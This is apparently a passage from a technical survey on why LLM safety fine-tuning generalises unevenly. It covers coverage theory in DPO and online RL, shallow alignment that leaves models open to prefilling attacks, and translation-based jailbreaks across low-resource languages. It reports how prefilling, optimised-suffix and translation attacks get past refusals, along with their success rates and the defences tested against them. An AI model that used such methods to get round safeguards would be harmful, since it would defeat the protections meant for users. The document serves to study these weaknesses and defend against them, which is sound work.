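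### Which inputs the learned change acts on

Two requests that mean the same thing to a person may not be similar to the model. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this with an artificial language, which let them control exactly what the safety data contained. Each input combined an operation with the material to perform it on, much as a real request combines "design" with "a bicycle" or "a bomb". Certain combinations were unsafe even though neither part was unsafe by itself. The researchers trained small models to carry out the operations, then fine-tuned them to refuse unsafe combinations by outputting a special empty token.

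Researchers subtracted a model's weights before safety fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and examined which inputs the difference affected. The difference acted mainly on unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones, whether the method was supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (training a model to stop giving particular responses). When the researchers enlarged the difference after supervised fine-tuning, the model resisted attacks better and still performed well on safe inputs, which suggests that the difference was responsible for the refusals.

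To imitate mismatched generalization, Jain and colleagues left some operations out of the safety data. Each omitted operation did the same thing as an included one, just as a request in another language can mean the same as one in English. When an attack using an omitted operation succeeded, the model's internal activity resembled its activity on safe inputs, and the change learned in safety fine-tuning had little effect. The model could carry out the operation but did not process the request as unsafe.

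This result explains how a refusal can fail to spread, but not how often that happens in real models. The analysis included only the attacks that succeeded. Models may also represent the artificial operations less similarly than they represent two human languages after pretraining on huge amounts of text in both. Safe and unsafe inputs did form separate clusters inside Llama-2 and Llama-3 after safety training, in a test using 500 instructions built to resemble the artificial ones. Together with the results from Lu and colleagues, the study suggests that refusals follow the model's own grouping of inputs. Where that grouping differs from the developer's, the model can refuse inputs it should answer and answer inputs it should refuse.

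### The pull of the starting model

In preference learning, the KL penalty limits how far behaviour can change even on prompts that are in the training data. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the best possible model has

π*(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, write it. If every response to a prompt has the same reward, the exponential factor cancels out and the best model behaves exactly like the starting model on that prompt.

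With only two responses, refusing and complying, the formula becomes

new odds of refusing = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose β = 0.25 and a model starts by refusing 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If the reward for refusing is 1 higher than the reward for complying, training raises refusals to 93%. If the reward model learned mostly from English comparisons and the reward difference in Swahili is only 0.1, refusals in Swahili rise to 27%. More training steps would not raise this further, because 27% is optimal under the objective. The developer would have to improve the reward model in Swahili or reduce β.

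Reducing β to remove unsafe behaviour on some inputs can also remove useful answers on others. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a model that only maximised a safety reward would tend to avoid answering at all. Reward models also contain errors, and a weaker penalty lets training exploit them more.

The training objective does not include prompts outside the training set. On those prompts, the model keeps its old behaviour except to the extent that updates on other inputs carry over. This is consistent with the suspicion of Kutasov and colleagues that models revert to pretraining behaviour where safety training is sparse, but does not prove it.

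### Global and local coverage

Even when a prompt is in the training data, important responses to it may be missing. Theorists describe this problem with coverage conditions, which compare the probability of a response under the trained model with its probability in the data. They call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the starting model, or reference policy π_ref, generated the responses in the data. Global coverage then requires a constant C such that

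π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy π, every response y and every prompt x that can occur in training.

Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 0.001 in the data and 0.1 under the trained policy. A sample of 1,000 responses from the data would contain it once on average and would miss it 37% of the time, but one in ten users of the trained model would receive it. Now suppose the reward model's estimate for this response is wrong by 1 and all its other estimates are exact. Its mean squared error is 0.001 on the data and 0.1 on the trained policy's responses, so it can look accurate in testing and still be badly wrong about what the policy has learned to do.

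If the reference policy gives a response with probability 0.001, global coverage requires the bound C to be at least 1,000, because it must hold even for a policy that always gives that response. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy (a KL ball). Raising the response's probability to 0.1 and shrinking all the others in proportion gives a KL divergence of about 0.37. In a ball of that size, no policy can make the response more than 100 times as likely as the reference policy does.

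Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs the global condition, while online reinforcement learning can work with the local one. Their counterexample for DPO has three possible responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. Suppose the best policy gives these two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%. DPO might make a small error on each and give them 57% and 38%. The remaining 5% has to go to the third response, which never appeared in the data and could be anything. The policy looks nearly perfect on the two responses in the data, but its divergence from the reference policy is infinite because it sometimes produces a response that the reference policy never does.

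The difference comes from where each method applies the penalty. DPO compares the new policy with the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. Online reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so the penalty applies to any strange responses the model begins to produce. Song and colleagues show that if the learned rewards stay between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. They also show that the loss in performance is at most of the order of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data, and C is the global constant for DPO and the local one for online reinforcement learning.

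The advantage may be small in practice. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound on the divergence is 20. A policy that always gave the harmful response from the example would have a divergence of only 6.9, so it would be inside the ball, and the local constant for that response would be 1,000, the same as the global one. Small balls can also contain very large ratios. Within a divergence of 0.37, a response's probability could rise from one in a billion to 2.3%, a ratio of 23 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can grow exponentially, and they do not claim that online methods need local coverage.

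Experiments with a method called HyPO still support the basic idea. HyPO adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the model's own fresh responses, and needs no new preference labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, adding the penalty reduced divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49 and raised the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO still did worse than full online reinforcement learning, so the penalty accounts for only part of the difference between DPO and online training. Because the task was summarisation, the results do not show how much the penalty would help safety.

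### What the coverage conditions leave out

Language models can't realistically satisfy global coverage if it is taken literally. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses. At least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ or less, so C must be at least 10⁵⁰. Xiong and colleagues likewise call uniform coverage of all prompts and responses extremely hard to satisfy. DPO often works anyway, which doesn't contradict the proof that it can fail, because the proof shows only that a bad policy can fit the data, not that training will find it.

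Similarity between responses is one reason that a gap in the preference data may do no harm. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the preference data covered only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and online learning raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data. When the team repeated the DPO experiment with 500 unrelated responses, half of them in the data, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses without any information about whether they were good. Whether a gap does harm therefore depends on what the model can infer from the surrounding examples, which a simple ratio of probabilities does not measure.

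More recent theory replaces the worst-case ratio with a less extreme measure, the coverage profile. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that a response drawn from the desired policy is at least N times as likely under that policy as under the current model. If the desired policy gives a certain refusal 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time, that refusal adds 10 percentage points to the profile at N = 100. A response that the desired policy almost never gives adds almost nothing, however large its ratio.

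Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A refusal with a probability of 0.001 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 draws. Some form of coverage is probably necessary for reinforcement learning too, although the theory is less complete. KL divergence can hide gaps in coverage because it averages log ratios. When the team trained models on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data distribution kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse.

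Coverage changes during online training, though Song and colleagues treat it as fixed. Once a model refuses slightly more often, its next batch of responses contains more refusals to learn from. Kim and colleagues analysed a version of DPO that collects new preferences on the current model's responses in every round. Ordinary DPO needs at least on the order of C/δ² comparisons to reach an error of δ, where C is a related measure of coverage. The online version needs about C × ln(1/δ), plus a term in 1/δ² that is not multiplied by C. With C = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the terms multiplied by C come to 100,000 comparisons for ordinary DPO and about 2,300 for the online version.

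Even the online version needs a first batch of about C comparisons, so a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows still takes many comparisons to teach. The result also assumes that the policy is a simple function of fixed features and that preferences come from a single reward. Real networks change their features during training, and people disagree about which response is better.

More basically, all of these results concern prompts from the training distribution. If nobody included Swahili prompts, a model can satisfy global coverage and still fail on every harmful request in Swahili. Rare prompts cause a similar problem to rare responses. If a region has 0.1% of the training prompts but 10% of real use, a reward error confined to that region counts 100 times as much in use as in training. Kim and colleagues also assume that the feedback is exact, and note that otherwise the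 model learns whatever preferences the judge has. If an automatic judge scores Swahili refusals incorrectly, each new round of online training will move the model closer to the judge's mistakes.

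## Early and late parts of a response

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Fine-tuning can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot at the first token and hardly at all at the fiftieth. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

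### How a few words can make a model look safe

Safety-trained models tend to open their refusals with stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To test how much these openings matter, Qi and colleagues started each response from two base models with a refusal phrase and let the model continue. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

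| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models can already continue a refusal once it has started, because in pretraining text "I cannot" is rarely followed by the thing being refused. Safety fine-tuning can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

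To check whether real models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained model with its base model on harmful answers to the 330 instructions. The answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position in an answer, the researchers gave both models the instruction and the answer so far, then measured the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

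This leaves models open to prefilling attacks, which supply the start of the response. Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise what would follow.

To fix this, they proposed adding the missing examples, in which a harmful answer begins and a refusal follows. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time the refusal came straight away, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included harmless instructions with the model's own original answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

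| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The repair also helped against attacks that its training did not include. On HEx-PHI, the success rate of attacks that add an optimised suffix to the prompt fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of attacks that vary the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Scores on general ability tests barely changed. The KL divergence at later positions rose, though the attack results are better evidence of safety.

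Models still often fail to refuse after longer harmful openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2-9B with the first 500 tokens of a harmful response already in place. The ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks, and a version trained with recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Yet a simple classifier using the models' internal activity recognised harmful responses almost perfectly, even 2,500 tokens in. The information needed to refuse was therefore still present in the models, but it mostly did not lead to a refusal.

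### Why training changes the opening most

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to gradients that are strong at early token positions and weaken at later ones (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, AAAI 2026). They argue that early tokens depend on less preceding text, and that later predictions also depend on early tokens, so parameters that affect the opening receive gradient from many parts of the loss.

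This account is not fully convincing. These models are transformers, which apply the same parameters and the same number of layers at every position. In supervised training they also receive the correct preceding text, so a late token's loss can affect the parameters as directly as an early token's. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but the evidence they plot is KL divergence and token counts.

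Qi and colleagues plotted gradients for a fine-tuning attack that raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's failure rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens. The loss was also largest there, because the model had learned to give harmful openings a very low probability. This suggests that gradients are large at the start because the model has most to learn there, as the prediction gap in the previous section implies. With a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's, the failure rate after this kind of attack was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

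*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* explains the pattern by how predictable a response becomes once it has started. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of responses if, for any small ε, there is a position t_c after which

probability of the correct next token > 1 − ε

The paper's first proposition is that the gradient of the next-token probabilities is then smaller than C√(2ε) at later positions, where C limits how strongly the model's scores respond to its parameters. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14C. The second proposition is that early positions supply most of the gradient in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A theorem extends this to many training steps, provided they are small enough, and shows that later predictions stay close to the base model's.

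The assumption is much stronger than the evidence supports. In tests on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C, which holds for any set of probabilities. The paper describes its measurements as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. The theorem also allows so little training that the opening of the response would barely change either, if early positions are about as sensitive to the parameters as later ones.

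A weaker condition would be enough for supervised training. The average gradient on a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the training data at that point. Suppose that half of the training refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" and the other half with "assist", and the base model already splits its probability the same way. The average gradient is then zero, even though neither word has a probability above 0.5.

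This explains why the later part of a refusal changes little, but not why a model continues a harmful answer. Supervised refusals contain no harmful answers to learn from. DPO uses harmful answers as the rejected responses, but it can make a whole response unlikely by changing only its opening. If the opening has a probability of 50% and the rest follows it 20% of the time, the full response has a probability of 10%. Cutting the opening's probability to 0.1% reduces this to 0.02%, but anyone who supplies the opening still gets the rest 20% of the time. Preference data may encourage this shortcut. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, a separate team, found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred responses is often concentrated in their early tokens.

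Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that, in reinforcement learning, a position receives gradient only if the choice of token there still affects the expected harm. Young calls the last such position the harm horizon. If a model complies 80% of the time and every compliant response is harmful, the opening determines whether the response is harmful, so later tokens receive no gradient.

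Young concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deep safety, but this depends on the early tokens determining whether a response is harmful. Suppose that 30% of the compliant responses switched to a refusal at token 20. That choice would account for more of the variance in harm (0.17) than the opening (0.08), and training could reinforce it. Current models seldom switch, so there is little to reinforce. Young proposes a penalty for failing to recover from a harmful opening, which provides some theoretical support for the recovery examples.

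The vulnerable part of a response is longer than a single token. In experiments on a prefilling attack, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) restored the model's internal signal of harm at different positions. Restoring it over the first half of the response, which included about seven generated tokens, brought the refusal rate back to 42%. The rate recovered to only 9% when the signal was restored at just the first position, and to 6% when it was restored over the second half.

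Position is only part of the explanation. The work on autoregressive consistency also tested attacks that insert harmful text partway through a refusal. With 50 harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on recovery examples failed 9.0% of the time when the harmful text came first and 22.3% when it followed part of a refusal. Training on harmful text at many positions, and choosing the worst position for the model each time, reduced the failure rate after a partial refusal to 3.4%, while the rate when harmful text came first was 11.0%. Models seem to continue whatever they have most recently begun, so recovery examples need to cover the middle of a response as well as the start.

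### Base-favoured tokens

Bach and colleagues propose a way to locate the parts of a response where safety training is incomplete. They call a token base-favoured if the base model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does after the same text. They count these tokens for harmful prompts with openings designed to get past a refusal and for ordinary harmless instructions.

| Position in response | Harmful contexts | Harmless contexts |
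|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| Sixteenth token onwards | 35 | 25 |

On HEx-PHI prompts, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 near the twentieth token. Bach and colleagues interpret the base-favoured tokens that remain at later positions as a sign that training was too weak there. The most common of these tokens were line breaks, punctuation and the end-of-text marker, with few openly harmful words.

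They then tested whether suppressing these tokens makes the model safer. While the model writes, their correction lowers the score of each base-favoured token:

new score = safety-trained score − α × (base score − safety-trained score)

where α sets the strength. In a prefilling attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correction cut the success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most of the nine general benchmarks changed by about a point or less, although ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, fell by 4.7 points. None of the nine measures over-refusal, so the correction might also have made the model refuse harmless requests.

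The correction requires running two models at once, so Bach and colleagues also built it into training, as a method called targeted completion. In harmful contexts, the method penalises the scores of the 100 tokens most favoured by the base model. The model also learns to imitate a teacher whose scores are 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the difference between the two. A stronger prefilling attack succeeded less often in all four models tested.

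| Model | Before | After targeted completion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the recovery examples from Qi and colleagues did almost as well, at 0.8%.

These are large improvements, but they do not show that base-favoured tokens mark incomplete training. Any fine-tuning that changes the model's probabilities must produce some base-favoured tokens, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising one token means lowering others. Suppose a base model gives three openings probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, where the first is a refusal and the other two are harmful. If fine-tuning changes these to 90%, 6% and 4%, the harmful openings become base-favoured because training has successfully made them less likely.

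The counts fit this reading better. They are highest in the first three positions, where the KL divergence shows that training changed the model most. If they measured unfinished training, they should be highest later, and targeted completion should have reduced them. But an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), reports that the most common base-favoured tokens became more frequent after targeted completion in all four models. Bach and colleagues see this as proof that the penalty worked as intended. The penalty did lower those tokens' scores, but this moved the model further from the base model and made the tokens more base-favoured.

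The counts also compare the base model of Llama 3.1 with the safety-trained model of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may come from changes Meta made between the two releases. Those changes could affect harmful and harmless contexts differently, so even the gap between the two contexts is hard to interpret.

The low KL divergence at later positions is ambiguous too. If the model has already refused, the base model would probably continue the refusal similarly, so safety training had nothing to change there. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring divergence on harmful answers, but small values can be misleading even then. Suppose a base model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off a harmful answer at each token, and safety training raises this to 2%. The divergence at each position is only about 0.04, but the chance of breaking off within 50 tokens rises from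 5% to 64%. Testing whether the model breaks off harmful answers is more informative than measuring divergence alone.

The decoding correction amplifies differences that fine-tuning has already made, so it could not have worked if fine-tuning had changed nothing after the supplied opening. Fine-tuning therefore probably does affect later tokens, but too weakly to stop the answer. This conclusion differs from the one Bach and colleagues draw, but it agrees with the internal signals of harm that Zhang and colleagues found. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and does not establish that post-training affects only style.

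### Making the decision before the answer

An alternative to deeper training is to have the model make its safety decision explicitly at the start of its response. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when its decision in the final turn matched the known nature of the conversation and a reply followed. Calculating this reward didn't require another model to judge the reply.

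The defence targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. The table gives the average share of safe responses on five benchmarks of such attacks, and the share of harmless prompts refused on the XSB benchmark.

| Model | Safe responses | Over-refusal on XSB |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| With the assessment prompt only | 66.3% | 33.8% |
| With the prompt and training | 90.4% | 54.4% |
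| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 15.6% |
| With the assessment prompt only | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| With the prompt and training | 93.4% | 56.8% |

Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the harmless XSB prompts. Some of the gain in safety may come from refusing more often. Attacks written by people also remained difficult. On the benchmark of these attacks, 58.5% of the trained Llama model's responses were safe.

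Ma and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the assessment prompt, using replies from the original model that contain no assessment or decision. They report that the divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, which would mean that training had moved the change from a refusal phrase to the assessment. However, they took the position of the decision from separate responses, so the plot does not directly show what happens during an assessment.

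Their experiments with forced decisions are stronger evidence. When the researchers wrote "refuse" into the decision, even the untrained models gave safe replies every time. When they wrote "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained models stayed far safer. The decision therefore controls the reply, but training also changed how the models reply after a bad decision. Removing the decision line from the method reduced safety more than any other change they tested, and much more than removing the assessment did.

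The protection still weakens later in the response. When harmful text followed a forced refusal, the trained Llama model's safety declined gradually, but the trained Qwen model did little better than its untrained version. Ma and colleagues designed the method for attackers who control only the user's messages. It offers less protection when an attacker can also write part of the model's response, as is possible with open models that anyone can run.

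Training a model to reason about safety may extend the effect of safety fine-tuning further into a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its reasoning-based training kept the KL divergence high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. Only attack tests can show whether such a model also recovers from a harmful passage late in a response.

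## Languages and groups of people

The best-known gaps in safety training are between languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from, and sent them to GPT-4. Translation raised the share of requests that got past the safeguards from under 1% to 79%, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. The original paper notes that Google charged two cents to translate 1,000 characters. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, and found harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

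Newer models do much better. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores safety from 0 to 1 on English prompts and on a full set of prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both, and the other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set than in English. English makes up a quarter of the full set, so the average drop from English to the other three languages is about 0.04. Some models' scores dropped more. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages.

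Smaller open models still have a clear gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but 35 of its 375 responses (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. If the true rate were the same in all six languages, the chance of no unsafe responses in English would be about 0.2%.

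A model can also fail differently in other languages than it does in English. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. A second model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in 11 other languages.

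### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A model's safety failure rate in Swahili may combine the effects of general weakness, prompts that are hard to refuse in any language, and problems specific to Swahili. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the student is a language model, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

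The researchers took 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families and ran each with up to four settings for randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses and agreed with two human annotators on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300. The probability of a safe response is

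P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The four main parameters are θ, β, γ and τ.

| Parameter | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | General robustness |
| β | Prompt | Difficulty in English |
| γ | Language | Extra difficulty for every prompt in that language |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of one prompt in one language |
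| δ | Model and language | One model's own advantage or handicap in that language |
| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose α = 2, θ = 1 and β = −0.5. In English, where γ, τ and δ are zero by definition, the probability of a safe response is σ(3), or 95%. If Swahili has γ = 0.3 and this model has δ = −0.1 there, the probability falls to 90%. A prompt with its own gap of τ = 0.6 lowers it further, to 73%. A developer would then look for what is wrong with that prompt in Swahili before retraining the model on Swahili in general.

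The data alone cannot determine all of these numbers, because raising γ for Swahili by 0.2 and lowering every Swahili τ by 0.2 leaves the predictions unchanged. To separate γ from τ, Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. They tested this method on simulated data in which half of the prompts had real gaps, drawn from the distribution estimated earlier. Of the chosen prompts, 27% had real gaps, compared with 50% under random choice. This rose to 60% when all the gaps ran in the same direction. The ranking of individual gaps is also somewhat unstable. When they refitted the model with reference languages other than English, two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 entries on average.

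Still, the estimates are good enough to make useful predictions. When one language was left out of the fitting, they separated safe from unsafe responses in that language with an AUC of 0.875. Large gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and more common in prompts about theft and weapons than in prompts about discrimination.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few of the largest gaps came from serious errors, such as translating "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the prompts they checked. They also examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and judged that 12 involved a concept foreign to the culture or wording that lost its threatening sense.

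### One dimension of safety

The formula gives each model a single value for general robustness, which makes sense only if models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could produce the correlations between prompts. On MultiJail, the first score accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the second. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, just above the threshold of 3 they had set, and they call that result borderline.

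The correlations do not establish the conclusion that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. A company that works hard on safety may produce a model that refuses requests about both fraud and weapons, even if the model learned the two refusals separately.

The 61 configurations also come from only 16 models, and changing the randomness setting barely altered a model's estimated robustness. Grok's failure rate reached 28.1%, while no other family's exceeded 11.8%. One family that far from the rest could produce a strong first dimension almost by itself. The finding supports describing each model with one overall safety value, at least on MultiJail, but it provides little evidence about what happens inside the models.

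### Models that fail more often in English

The failure rate was highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude ones. On average, the Grok configurations failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. For the eight without reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

Failure to understand the prompts does not explain why Grok seemed safer in Bengali. A second model found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. After correcting for these, Grok's failure rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in any low-resource language. Bad translations do not explain the difference either, since poorly translated prompts tended to look less safe than expected.

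The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence, because those configurations failed on only about 3% of prompts, so small differences decide which language comes last. On XSafety, English was again the weakest language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations joined the list and eight Grok configurations left it, so the choice of prompts also matters. Zhang and colleagues do not have an explanation for the pattern, but suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

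Other tests have found similar cases. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 was safe on 98.7% of prompts overall, but on crime propaganda prompts it was safe on 55% in English and 96.5% in German. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that a Llama model failed most often in English. The Turkish results above, however, come from a Llama model that was safest in English, so the direction of the gap can change with the test.

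### Seventy-nine languages

Zhang and colleagues used nine languages besides English. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To separate the effect of translation from general weakness, Migone counted a failure only if the model had answered the same prompt safely in English:

bypass rate = share of prompts with unsafe answers in another language, among prompts with safe answers in English

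Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Failures were concentrated in certain language families, which were largely the same across models. However, this shared ranking of languages is hard to distinguish from a ranking by how badly translation breaks down. The models still differed in how they handled the languages after every control that Migone applied.

These rates would be above zero even if translation made no difference, because a model can answer the same prompt safely in one run and unsafely in the next. Suppose a model fails half of the time on 20% of prompts and never on the rest. In one run, it answers 90% of the prompts safely. If testers send those safely answered prompts again in English, the model fails on 5.6% of them. The reported rates are far above this, but a second English run would show how much to subtract.

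Conditioning on English safety also makes it harder to rank models. Migone estimated the same quantity with three conditioning schemes, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes even though their responses stayed the same. A hypothetical example with 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones shows how this can happen.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English, easy prompts | 100 | 100 |
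| Safe in English, hard prompts | 0 | 100 |
| Unsafe after translation, easy prompts | 20 | 10 |
| Unsafe after translation, hard prompts | not counted | 50 |
| Bypass rate on the model's own safe prompts | 20% | 30% |
| Bypass rate on prompts both handled safely | 20% | 10% |

Model B is better on easy prompts and is the only one that refuses hard prompts in English. Its bypass rate is still higher under the first scheme, because Model A fails the hard prompts in English and so is not tested on them in other languages. The second scheme is fairer to Model B, but it leaves out the hard prompts. Migone's study is therefore good evidence that safe answers in English often do not carry over to other languages, but it is a poor basis for choosing one model over another.

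### When a model does not understand the request

A model that cannot understand a harmful request can look safe or unsafe depending on how testers define failure. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Yoruba. It understands 30, refuses 10 of these and helps with the other 20. It answers the remaining 70 with nonsense. The failure rate is 90% if testers count every response except a refusal as a failure, and 20% if they count only harmful content. Among the requests the model understood, the rate is 67%.

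Published safety results for the same model can differ widely. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports an unsafe-response rate of no more than 10.7% for that model in any language tested. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so a failure to understand the prompts may not account for the whole difference. The second test also left out prompts asking for copyrighted text after the researchers noticed that the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On those prompts, the model was safer in Yoruba because it lacked the ability to comply.

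Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension directly in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful English prompts, many of them about Nigerian politics and ethnic groups, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language judged the responses of six models, scoring separately whether each response was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. An English answer to a Yoruba prompt counted as understanding if it addressed the content, but incoherent, repetitive or off-topic text did not.

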